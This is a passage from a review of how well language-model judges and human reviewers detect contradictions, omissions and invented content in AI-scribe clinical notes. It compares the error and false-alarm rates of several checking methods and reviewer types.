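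This help is also least needed for age and sex, because a working scribe could take both from the patient's record, as the paper acknowledges, and a few fixed rules can compare them within a note. Naming the wrong side or body part is more dangerous. Given two examples, the model found only one of five such errors, while the expert found all five with two false alarms. Some of those five may have been debatable, like the foot and the toe, but the model's result is still poor.

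The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its conclusion. In 2024, a large language model with well-chosen instructions could compare details that a note stated outright. It could not reliably judge whether a plan followed from a history, and the five reviewers agreed too little on that question to provide a firm standard.

### What newer models have done on similar checks

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. The closest recent evidence comes from other kinds of text, and it shows progress but still a substantial error rate.

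Models had trouble detecting contradictions within a single document for some time after Llama 2. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tested models such as Claude 3 Sonnet on three kinds of contradiction. Those within a single document were generally the hardest to detect, with accuracy between 0.006 and 0.456 depending on the model and its instructions.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, gave a much newer model, GPT-6 Sol, a similar task. It read 891 news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories, about half of which contained a planted self-contradiction. Like the reviewers in the 2024 study, it had no other text to consult. It missed 31% of the contradictions and raised false alarms on 13% of the documents without one. At these error rates, a checker reading 1,000 clinical notes, 50 of which contradicted themselves, would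 flag about 35 of those 50 and about 124 of the other 950.

Clinical notes are shorter than many of those documents, which may make the task easier, but they also contain more jargon. The test used one fixed prompt and asked for a verdict without an explanation, so a better prompt might improve the result. The model's stated confidence would be little help in telling correct flags from false ones, because GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 69% of its mistakes across all five kinds of error in the study.

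Liu and colleagues also tested decision models, which choose between fixed answers and give a probability for each. The best one on this task, from Perplexity, missed 45% of the contradictions but wrongly flagged only 5% of the documents without any. It cost about 0.5% as much as GPT-6 Sol. It caught 91% of the contradictions created by inserting a sentence but only 32% of those created by replacing one. A scribe that writes "right knee" instead of "left knee" in the plan has made a replacement error, so the 32% figure may be the better guide to clinical notes.

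The test on clinical text that comes closest to this question uses the real hospital notes in the MEDEC collection of Ben Abacha and colleagues. GPT-5 did slightly worse on these notes than two doctors, even with optimised instructions.

Studies of radiology reports disagree about how well language models find errors. According to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors planted in 200 reports, including confusions of left and right, while senior radiologists caught 89.3%. A generative tool built to find left-right errors scored 97.4% on a set of reports where an older commercial product scored 36%. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, were much less favourable about two general-purpose models that were given no examples. A tool built for one narrow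 question may be more dependable than a general model that has to look for every kind of error.

Some recent studies don't compare the language model's judgments with people's. In *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, three language models rated notes for internal consistency with nothing to compare the notes against. The researchers describe such ratings as a measure of how plausible a note seems. Fatehi and colleagues used an LLM judge for their structural fidelity score. They inspected ten notes that fell just short of the score's threshold and found real faults, such as a generic plan after an assessment that named specific diagnoses. This is evidence that the rejections were fair, but it doesn't show how many faulty notes passed.

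The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found median kappas between 0.59 and 0.93 for language models as judges, far better than Llama 2's results on body part and coherence. It recommends that models handle routine checks and pass uncertain or high-stakes cases to experts. This would be a sensible way to use a consistency checker, but a model as overconfident as GPT-6 Sol would send experts too few of its mistakes.

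One reading of "coherent" is probably harder to judge than the other for newer models too. Fox and colleagues gave eight designs of LLM judge pairs of notes that differed by one error, along with the transcript. The judges scored the note with the error below the corrected one in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when something was missing, which is what two of the three medical experts had looked for.

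## Why are omissions so hard to detect, and what helps?

The gap between the judges' scores on added or altered content and on missing content comes from a study that Fox and colleagues published in August 2026. They have a commercial interest in the results, because one of the judges they tested comes from the production system of their employer, Composo, and the main method they recommend is their own design. They released the test notes, the instructions and the judges' verdicts, so others can check the work.

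### Building notes with a known gap

To test whether a judge finds an omission, a researcher needs a note that certainly lacks one particular fact and is otherwise complete. Public reference notes don't qualify, because every one that the team audited already had gaps of its own. Fox and colleagues therefore made their own test notes:

1. A language model read only the transcript and listed the facts that a complete note should contain. Three further model calls checked the list.
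2. A model corrected the reference note against the list. The result is the clean note.
3. A model mapped every place where the clean note states each fact, and a model from another company checked the map.
4. The team deleted one fact from the clean note, or added or altered one statement, and other models checked the edit.

Each faulty note is paired with a clean version. The set has 500 pairs, and the main results use 495 of them, from 112 consultations. The faulty note has an omission in 293 of these pairs and an addition or altered detail in the other 202. The consultations are all in English, all role-played or invented, and mostly from general practice or outpatient clinics.

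The test depends on the fact lists, so the team checked them against 27 consultations they had written themselves, along with a list of the facts in each. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts from the transcripts alone.

Deleting a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed, usually because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The final set therefore has three kinds of omission: 150 complete removals, 86 in which a fragment of the fact remains, and 57 in which another part of the note still states the fact in full.

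### Grading how much a fact matters

A missing drug allergy is much worse than a missing remark about the weather, so the team also needed a stable way to grade importance. Without guidance, two generations of one company's model gave the same grade to 66% of 171 items, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. Most of the disagreements were in the same direction. Of the 52 items that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

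Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with three questions, to be answered in order:

1. Would this error lead the next clinician to act differently? If so, the fact is critical.
2. Would it remove a safety net or create a later risk, as a missing allergy does? If so, the fact is also critical.
3. Would it seriously weaken the note as a record? If so, the fact is supporting. If not, it is peripheral.

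With the rubric, models from two different companies reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 items, though part of that gain comes from an easier comparison. When the team went back to the harder design, which matched items from separately written lists, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56, still a large improvement on 0.18. A clinician from outside the study later applied the rubric to 12 findings from another of the team's projects. Nine grades matched and three were one grade away.

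### What eight judges missed

The team built eight LLM judges by combining three two-way choices. Each judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once, or eight times with the answers combined. All eight judges used GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off to keep costs at the level of a typical deployed check.

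Fox and colleagues scored each judge in two ways. The first, paired discrimination, gives a pair of notes 1 point if the judge scores the faulty note below the matching clean note, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise. One judge scored the faulty note lower in 27% of omission pairs and tied in 63%, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or 0.585. In the other 10%, it scored the note that omitted a fact higher.

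In real use there is no clean version of the note to compare with, so the team also measured how often each judge flagged a note when shown only that note. The last two columns of the table give the detection rate on notes with an omission and the false-alarm rate on clean notes.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
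|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
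| Support and completeness | Score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Judges that check only for support unsurprisingly do badly on omissions, because their instructions don't mention omissions. But even the judges in the bottom four rows, which were told to look for missing information, reached at most 0.634. The two that answered yes or no caught about 40% of the omissions but also flagged almost a third of the clean notes. None of the eight judges could identify notes with omissions at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

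The result depends partly on the model. When the team ran two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, they scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, so the gap remained. One of the two did become mildly useful on single notes, with a detection rate of about 20% and a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so the improvement may come from the model or from the extra reasoning.

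### An omission leaves nothing to point at

A judge can check an added statement by looking for support in the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no text in the note to start from. Asking "is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to check, which Fox and colleagues think is the main cause of the detection gap.

Evidence from outside medicine fits this explanation. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%, and no model exceeded 40% on the code. When the researchers inserted stray lines instead of removing any, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. Scores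 on omissions were about 57 points lower on average.

Fu and colleagues suggest that omissions are hard to detect because of how these models process text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which handle each word by calculating how relevant the other words in the input are to it. A deleted line has no words, so nothing in the calculation represents it. To test this idea, they put a marker wherever a line was missing, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. But the markers also reveal where every gap is, which would make the task easier under almost any explanation, so the result is consistent with the idea but doesn't settle it.

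These models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. But clinical notes are harder in two ways. Nobody can mark a gap without already knowing what is missing, and a judge has to find the few omissions that matter among hundreds of harmless ones. *AbsenceBench* also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may struggle with notes that lack a single fact.

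Doctors may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. That was a different task, so the comparison is only rough.

### Remedies that only change how often the judge complains

If omissions are hard to detect because they leave the judge nothing to check, better wording or more votes should help only a little, which is what happened. Across the eight designs, asking about completeness raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05, as did using a score instead of yes or no. Asking the judge eight times added less. These changes mostly affected how often the judge flagged notes in general, whether good or bad.

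Explicitly telling a judge to report omissions can help it detect them. The instructions for Composo's production judge state that omissions are not errors, because Composo designed it to look for false statements. When the team deleted this exclusion, detection of omissions fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. When they also told the judge to report clinically significant omissions, detection rose to 25.6%, which still left about three quarters undetected. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% each time, and this was the only change in wording that caught more omissions without raising that rate.

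The team also tried GEPA, a program that has one model read another's mistakes and rewrite that model's instructions. The most promising rewrite improved paired discrimination by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 new ones. Anyone who tunes a judge this way should test the final instructions on notes not used for tuning.

Setting the reasoning mode to high raised the plain completeness judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it hardly improved a carefully written judge with eight worked examples. Scores on added or altered content also rose, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close.

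DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University reached a similar conclusion on a different task in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*. They asked three models whether chatbot answers to patients' medical questions left out anything important, and compared the models' judgments with clinicians' annotations. The AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a randomly chosen complete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Even with the models' ratings, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

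Worked examples made these judges look much better than they were. On one set of answers, examples raised Llama 3.3's F1 from 0.07 to 0.61, mainly because it began to call many more answers incomplete. Its AUC also rose, from 0.53 to 0.63, although DeLucia and colleagues describe AUC as flat throughout. Adding examples lowered GPT-5 mini's AUC from 0.64 to 0.58, so they were not a reliable remedy.

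Even when a model judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician's reason was that it didn't warn about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model's was that it didn't list the warning signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

In DeLucia and colleagues' test, OpenBioLLM, a model with extra medical training, had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.59 for detecting missing content. They cite an earlier study by Diekmann and colleagues in which the same model agreed with human annotators on 89% of verdicts about missing content, but this is raw agreement, which can be high simply because few answers are incomplete.

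### Listing the facts first

Omissions are easier to detect when a program lists the facts in the transcript and checks whether the note contains each one, rather than checking in general whether anything is missing.

The idea goes back to *MED-OMIT* (2023), by Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues at the health company Curai. It used GPT-4 to list the facts in a consultation and mark those missing from a summary of the patient's history. A fact counted as missing even if only part of it was gone, such as "severe" from "severe pain". GPT-4 also listed possible diagnoses and graded each fact by its importance to them. A missing critical fact scored 1 point, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1. For a tired, dizzy patient, low haemoglobin scored 1 and a trip to Vermont 0.1, although the trip would matter a lot if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

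To protect facts of that kind, the program also gave each fact a uniqueness score. If three facts all pointed to inflammation, each scored 1/3, because the other two would still reveal it. A fact that was the only evidence for its diagnosis scored 1. The penalty for a missing fact was the higher of its importance and its uniqueness:

omission score = sum over missing facts of max(importance, uniqueness)

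Three doctors reviewed 330 facts. They agreed with the program on 80% of its decisions about whether a fact was missing and on 89.3% of its importance grades. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw the program's grade and had to change it only if they disagreed. ROUGE and BERTScore had no significant correlation with the omission score for GPT-4's summaries.

Grading facts by their effect on the diagnosis can underrate important ones. In the invented knee consultation, the penicillin allergy doesn't help explain the knee pain, so this method would probably give it a low weight, but Fox and colleagues' rubric classes a missing drug allergy as critical.

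Their own program, here called the fact pipeline, works as follows:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the facts that matter clinically. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest with the rubric.
3. A third model checks whether each fact is present, partly present or absent in the note. The second model rechecks those marked absent.
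4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the knee note, the list would include "allergic to penicillin: rash". That fact is critical under the rubric and the check finds no mention of it in the note, so the doctor sees a warning with the allergy and a quote from the patient.

The other method that worked puts the same procedure into a single long prompt. The prompt, which GEPA produced in an early search, mainly tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. It did poorly at first because the model had no room to reason. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 could follow the instruction, and it gave most clean notes 10 out of 10. The method therefore flags any note that scores below 10 in at least two of three runs.

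| Method | Omissions caught | Critical omissions caught | False-alarm rate | What the warning contains | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | not reported | 6.5% | A score | $0.036 |
| Fact pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation | $0.45 |
| Single long prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | A score | $0.046 per run |

The long prompt's rates come from three runs, which together cost about $0.14 per note, less than a third of the pipeline's price. The pipeline is cheaper if a service checks several notes from the same consultation, because it can reuse the list of facts. The two methods also catch different notes, so a service might use both.

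Both methods still miss most omissions. The pipeline is also poor at detecting additions, because an invented examination doesn't remove any fact from the list. Its paired discrimination on added or altered content was 0.66, lower than that of any of the eight judges, while the long prompt scored 0.98. The pipeline therefore needs a separate check for unsupported statements.

Fact lists can also help prevent omissions. In *ASCRIBE*, the Thai note-writing system, the model lists facts with supporting quotations before it writes the note. This raised the completeness scores of leading models by up to 10.3 points over ordinary instructions. But the score may favour notes written this way, because it also checks them against a list of facts that a model drew up.

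### Why an average hides a missing fact

Many fact-based checkers report the share of facts that a note covers, which changes little when one fact is missing. If a consultation has 38 facts, omitting one lowers coverage by 2.6 percentage points. In Fox and colleagues' test, clean notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. Clean notes already fall short of full coverage by nearly two facts on average, so one more missing fact is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

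The team compared two ways of combining the same model verdicts, the average and the critical-fact rule, on 131 notes with an omission. The notes came from consultations that had not been used in any prompt search. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the average caught 7.6% of the omissions and the rule caught 20.6%.

Fox and colleagues devised the rule after seeing these results, so it could have fit them by chance. They then applied it to the full set, where it caught 27.8% of the 162 omission notes they had not used to devise it, a slightly higher share than before.

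Checking facts one at a time also matters more than having the list of facts. An ordinary judge's paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63 when the team gave it the list but still asked for a single score. A version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79.

A longer list of facts can lead a checker to flag clean notes. A simple checker modelled on a popular open-source toolkit listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note missing even one of them. It flagged 98.7% of the clean notes, because doctors have no good reason to write down 62 facts about a routine visit. The grades let the pipeline ignore facts that a good note can leave out.

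### What a clinic would see

Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 notes and 150 of them have an omission. At the rates above, the fact pipeline would flag about 37 of those 150 notes and about 23 of the 850 without omissions.

| Method | Faulty notes flagged (of 150) | Sound notes flagged (of 850) | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 12 | 55 | 18% |
| Fact pipeline | 37 | 23 | 62% |
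| Single long prompt | 55 | 53 | 51% |

Flagging notes at random would be right 15% of the time, so the best ordinary judge adds almost nothing. About six in ten of the pipeline's warnings would be right, and each names a fact that a doctor can look up in seconds. But 113 notes with an omission would pass without a warning, so the absence of a warning doesn't show that a note is complete. The pipeline's false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 112 clean notes, 3 of which were flagged. Its 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, so the clinic could see between about 8 and 65 false warnings.

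Real notes are messier than the test notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes written by commercial scribes, drawn from their separate census of such products. A panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found no fault in the other 174. With the thresholds unchanged, the pipeline caught 51.7% of the omissions but flagged 22.4% of the notes without a confirmed fault. The long prompt caught more of the omissions (85.1%) but also flagged more of the notes without a confirmed fault (44.2%).

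In the clinic example, the pipeline would now flag 78 faulty notes and 190 sound ones, so about seven in ten of its warnings would be wrong. Each test note was complete except for one planted gap, whereas the scribes' notes left out many things. The pipeline judged 2.0 facts absent per scribe note, compared with 1.1 per test note. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the census panel let pass, so the actual false-alarm rates could be lower.

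The long prompt did better with a stricter threshold, catching 32.2% of the omissions in the scribes' notes at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, while the best ordinary judge caught 29.9% at 9.8%. The team did not reset the pipeline's rule, so its performance on these notes at a tolerable false-alarm rate is unknown. The pipeline did flag 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them its warning identified the fact that the panel had found missing. A clinic that buys such a checker should set the threshold on its own notes and not rely on the vendor's published rates.

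### Does the test favour the method?

Fox and colleagues built the test by having Claude Opus 5 list facts from transcripts, and the pipeline uses the same model for the same step. The pipeline might therefore do well because it repeats the steps that created the faults, rather than because it finds the omissions that matter to a doctor.

One of the team's replies is a comparison with the simple checker with 62 facts, whose list was written with different instructions and a different model. On the same pairs, its paired discrimination was 0.80, as good as the pipeline's best run. This suggests that the pipeline's advantage doesn't depend on sharing a model with the test. But the simple checker also lists facts, so this result doesn't address the deeper worry that a list of facts may be the wrong standard for a good note.

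The model's lists included 646 of the 650 facts written by people, which is a better answer to that worry because it shows that the lists cover what human authors considered necessary. However, they averaged 42 required facts per consultation, compared with 24 in the human lists, and the team had to shorten the model's lists before using them.

A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict or whether the team had altered the note. He agreed with the pipeline on all ten. In six of them, the pipeline had correctly identified the deleted fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and the ordinary judge had passed the note.

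This evidence is useful but has clear limits. The physician was Sebastian Fox, the lead author, who had designed the test. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. In two cases the ordinary judge may have been reacting to another fault that the physician wasn't asked about, and without these the result is eight out of eight. The sample contains only cases where the two methods disagreed, so it gives no information about omissions that both missed.

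The same physician was less convinced by the grades. Of ten facts that had triggered the critical-fact rule, he judged only one critical before seeing the program's grade. After reading the program's explanations, he accepted six as critical, and he considered all ten at least worth recording. The rule therefore seems to find real gaps but overstate how serious some of them are.

No clinician outside the team has judged whether the deleted facts are important omissions, which Fox and colleagues call the main open question about their results. The test on real scribe notes helps a little because nobody planted those omissions, but the team identified them in its own census.

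DeLucia and colleagues excluded one result because of the same circularity. On one of their two datasets, judges using checklists written by clinicians had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93, but the same checklists had determined which answers counted as complete. On the other dataset, where a model wrote the checklists, AUC was 0.50 to 0.51, no better than chance. This second result is the clearest evidence against fact listing as a general solution.

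The difference is probably that a model can extract the list of facts from a consultation, but has to guess what a clinician would want in the answer to a patient's question, because the question contains few facts. If so, fact listing should work for clinical notes when a good transcript exists, but help much less when the checker has only the note.

### A fact missing from one section but present in another

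The 57 omissions that neither method could find are those in which the team deleted a fact from its main place in the note but left it in another passage. The critical-fact rule flagged none of them, and the long prompt flagged 4 (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate. The best of the eight judges had a paired discrimination of 0.53.

The pipeline checks whether a fact appears anywhere in the note. If a scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of the allergy list but writes "avoid penicillin" in the plan, the correct result is "present".

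Fox and colleagues argue that such a note is still flawed, because the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases, so a reader would have to go through the whole note to find it. A doctor who opens the allergy list before prescribing would not see the warning. But in 37 of the 61 cases the fact survived in the assessment and plan, which a colleague taking over the patient's care often reads first. The harm therefore depends on which section lacks the fact and who is reading.

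A more capable checker may help. With Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the facts, the pipeline's paired discrimination on these notes rose to 0.64, so the checker did pick up some signal. The rule still flagged none of the notes, because it triggers only when a critical fact is absent from the whole note.

These cases are omissions between sections, in which the plan relies on something that the history or the findings don't record. Fox and colleagues suggest checking whether each fact appears in the section where it belongs, for example whether an allergy is in the allergy list and not just somewhere in the note. Their published map of where each fact appears would provide the section labels, but they haven't tested the idea.

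The knee note has the opposite gap, because low mood appears in the history but not in the plan. Even a section-by-section check against the transcript would miss it, since the doctor never made a plan for the low mood and the transcript therefore contains none. To catch it, a checker would have to list the problems in the history and determine whether the plan addresses each one.

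## Who should review the notes, and does clinical training matter?

Researchers judge an automatic checker by how well it agrees with human reviewers, so the choice of reviewer determines what counts as a fault. Reviewers differ in their medical knowledge and in the sources they can check the note against. A medical secretary who has the transcript can find an omission that a senior physician who has only the note cannot.

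### Four kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | Compares the note with | Can see | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Own memory of the consultation | Examinations and reasoning that nobody voiced | Small wrong details that read well |
| Independent clinician | Recording or transcript | Additions, wrong values, omissions that matter, unsuitable plans | Anything that happened in silence |
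| Trained annotator or scribe | Transcript | Additions, wrong values, text in the wrong section | Whether an inference is sound or an omission matters |
| Lay reader | Often the note alone | Conflicting ages, sexes or sides of the body | Conflicts that take medical knowledge to notice |

Much of this table is inferred from what each reviewer knows and has access to, because few studies give the same notes to different kinds of reviewer. Patients usually lack clinical training, but they were at the consultation, and Healthwatch found that they sometimes spot errors professionals have missed.

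The treating clinician has the best information, but signing a note is not the same as auditing it. In a study by Taylor and colleagues (2026), physicians assessing notes from their own clinics found no significant errors in 337 of 356 scribe notes (94.7%). Fox and colleagues describe the error count as a likely undercount.

Doctors' edits are a poor substitute for a review. Across 960 notes, Taylor's physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A doctor may leave a note unchanged because it is correct or because they haven't read it, and may edit one heavily only because they prefer a different style. Editing also varied among the UK general practitioners in *Ambient AI in primary care* who used scribes, where 41% reported correcting nearly all their generated notes and 16% reported correcting a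 tenth or fewer.

Planting errors in drafts is a more direct test of how well doctors read them. In a study of AI-drafted patient messages by Biro and colleagues (2025), cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. Doctors who sign a note have just held the consultation and may do better, but the result is a reason to doubt that a signature means the errors have been found.

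### Documentation staff and general practitioners as reviewers

Two older studies show how trained annotators and independent clinicians review notes. The software that wrote the notes is long out of date, but the problems the reviewers had are still relevant.

In *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (Krishna, Khosla and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators judged the notes that three programs wrote for 45 conversations. The annotators came from clinical transcription, billing and similar departments, and had helped write the reference notes for the same collection. They could search the conversation while recording whether each sentence was factually correct, repetitive, clinically irrelevant, incoherent or in the wrong section.

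The annotators marked 341 of the 3,501 sentences as false and left only 46 (1.3%) undecided. Trained non-clinicians can therefore usually decide whether a conversation supports a sentence. But no clinician labelled the same sentences, so the study does not show how often the annotators were right.

Some sentences would have been hard for them to judge. One program wrote that a patient had a history of heart disease because the conversation mentioned digoxin, a heart drug. A reviewer can't decide whether that is a fair inference or an addition without knowing what else doctors prescribe digoxin for.

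The form also limited what the annotators could report. One note recorded that the patient both denied and confirmed chest pain, because the doctor had asked about two different times. The conversation supported both statements, and the form had no question about whether sentences conflicted. For omissions, the annotators gave each note a single comprehensiveness score out of 5 and did not list what was missing. A physician using the same form would have faced the same limits.

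Moramarco and colleagues had five practising general practitioners each listen to 57 mock consultations and then correct five notes per consultation, four written by software and one by the doctor who held the consultation. Nobody told them that a human had written one of the notes. They listed every wrong statement and omission, and marked as critical those that could create legal liability. The work took each of them about 30 hours.

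| Average per note | Doctor's own note | Generated notes |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect statements | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Time to correct | 96.5 seconds | 136.4 seconds |

The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but also handles counts, rankings and any number of raters. Alpha was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 for the number of omissions. Krippendorff puts the lowest acceptable value at about 0.67.

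Two doctors can count the same number of faults but mark different ones, so the team also compared the words each had marked. The overlap, measured by F1 score, was 0.43 for incorrect statements and 0.27 for omissions.

A sixth clinician, who led the training, reread two of the doctors' own notes to find out why the reviewers had faulted them. One contained real errors. It said that the patient's wife and children had been vomiting, when only one child had. He found nothing wrong in the other note, where the reviewers had marked medical conditions as errors because the consulting doctor had inferred them rather than heard them from the patient. The study also attributes much of the disagreement over omissions to style, since some doctors write down nearly everything and others only the essentials.

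### How often do clinicians agree that something is an error?

Moramarco's reviewers had to find the errors as well as judge them, but clinicians agree poorly even when possible errors are already flagged. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, with an agreement of 0.24 on Gwet's AC1.

AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

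chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of all verdicts that say "genuine". When nearly every verdict is the same, chance agreement is close to 0, so a few mistakes do not lower AC1 as much as they lower kappa. Lopsided verdicts are therefore unlikely to explain the result of 0.24. Chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is at most 0.5, so two of these clinicians agreed on at most about 62% of the flags (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5).

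*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists used a shared guideline to judge which flags from an AI auditor were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were used as the reference.

In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), five qualified doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist checked whether planted errors were meaningful or trivial edits. Two reviewers judged each error, and they agreed on 81 of 117 (69.2%). Much of the disagreement was over whether the subtler errors would change how a clinician treated the patient.

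More training does not reliably make reviewers agree more. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* compared twelve radiologists at three levels of seniority. Across its two test settings, the lowest agreement between any pair was a kappa of 0.02, between two fully qualified attending radiologists. The highest was 0.66, between an attending and a resident, who was still in training.

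Studies that compare the average scores of different professions mostly find little difference. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, physicians and psychologists rated scribe notes similarly, except that the psychologists found them less succinct. The samples are small, so they could miss a real difference, and all the reviewers had some clinical training. The most direct comparison with people who have none is Brake and Schaaf's, in which the non-experts did better than the experts on age and sex but applied a harsher and less uniform standard to the plan.

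### What the PDQI-9 measures

Many studies ask reviewers to rate the whole note instead of counting errors. The usual tool is the PDQI-9 (Physician Documentation Quality Instrument), which dates from 2012 and was validated on internal medicine admission notes. Reviewers score the note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on nine qualities, for a total of 9 to 45: up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent.

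Only the internal consistency item directly rates whether a note contradicts itself, but the score does not show which statements conflict. Suppose a reviewer gives the invented knee note 4 on every item, then notices that the plan names the wrong knee and lowers accuracy and internal consistency to 2. The total drops from 36 to 32. A correct but rambling note could easily score 32 as well.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compares notes written by Suki's software with notes written by specialists, using recordings of 97 outpatient visits in five specialties. Most of the researchers worked at Suki. For each visit, the software wrote one note and a specialist who had not been there wrote another from the recording. Two reviewers from the same field rated both notes on a modified PDQI-9 without knowing which was which.

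The specialists' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and the scribe's 4.20. Reviewers rated the specialists' notes as more accurate, more succinct and more internally consistent, and the scribe's as more thorough and better organised. They found invented content in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the specialists'. They still preferred the scribe's note in 47% of comparisons and the specialist's in 39%, so overall preference is a poor guide to accuracy.

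A later study with the same kind of scale found the opposite on two of these qualities. According to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*, 30 blinded raters compared notes from 11 scribe tools with notes by 18 people on five standardised cases. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the scribes did especially badly on thoroughness and organisation, as well as usefulness. Both results may be right, because the products, the human writers and the cases all differed, but PDQI-9 scores from different studies cannot be compared.

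### Why reviewers can look as if they agree

Palm and colleagues report high agreement between their reviewers in three of the five specialties. They used a statistic called rWG:

rWG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings)

When most notes score 4 or 5, reviewers can easily reach a high rWG even if they disagree about which notes are better. Random ratings on a five-point scale have a variance of 2. If one reviewer gives a note 4 and the other gives it 5, the variance is 0.5 and rWG is 0.75, which counts as high. If the first reviewer gives note A 4 and note B 5, and the second does the reverse, both notes have an rWG of 0.75 although the reviewers rank them in opposite order.

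Alpha is stricter because it measures whether reviewers tell the same notes apart. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026), nine physicians at a Swiss hospital rated 150 generated discharge notes on a modified PDQI-9, and alpha was only 0.33. Pairs of physicians agreed on which of two models they preferred 62% to 74% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%.

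Suki's researchers have since criticized the scale in a 2026 white paper, described in Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*. In their study of 84 paired notes from four specialties, reviewers disagreed about what counted as a hallucination, and their accuracy ratings were unreliable. The researchers argue that a scale for overall quality is unsuited to finding an invented dose or a missing diagnosis, and that reviewers should mark errors sentence by sentence.

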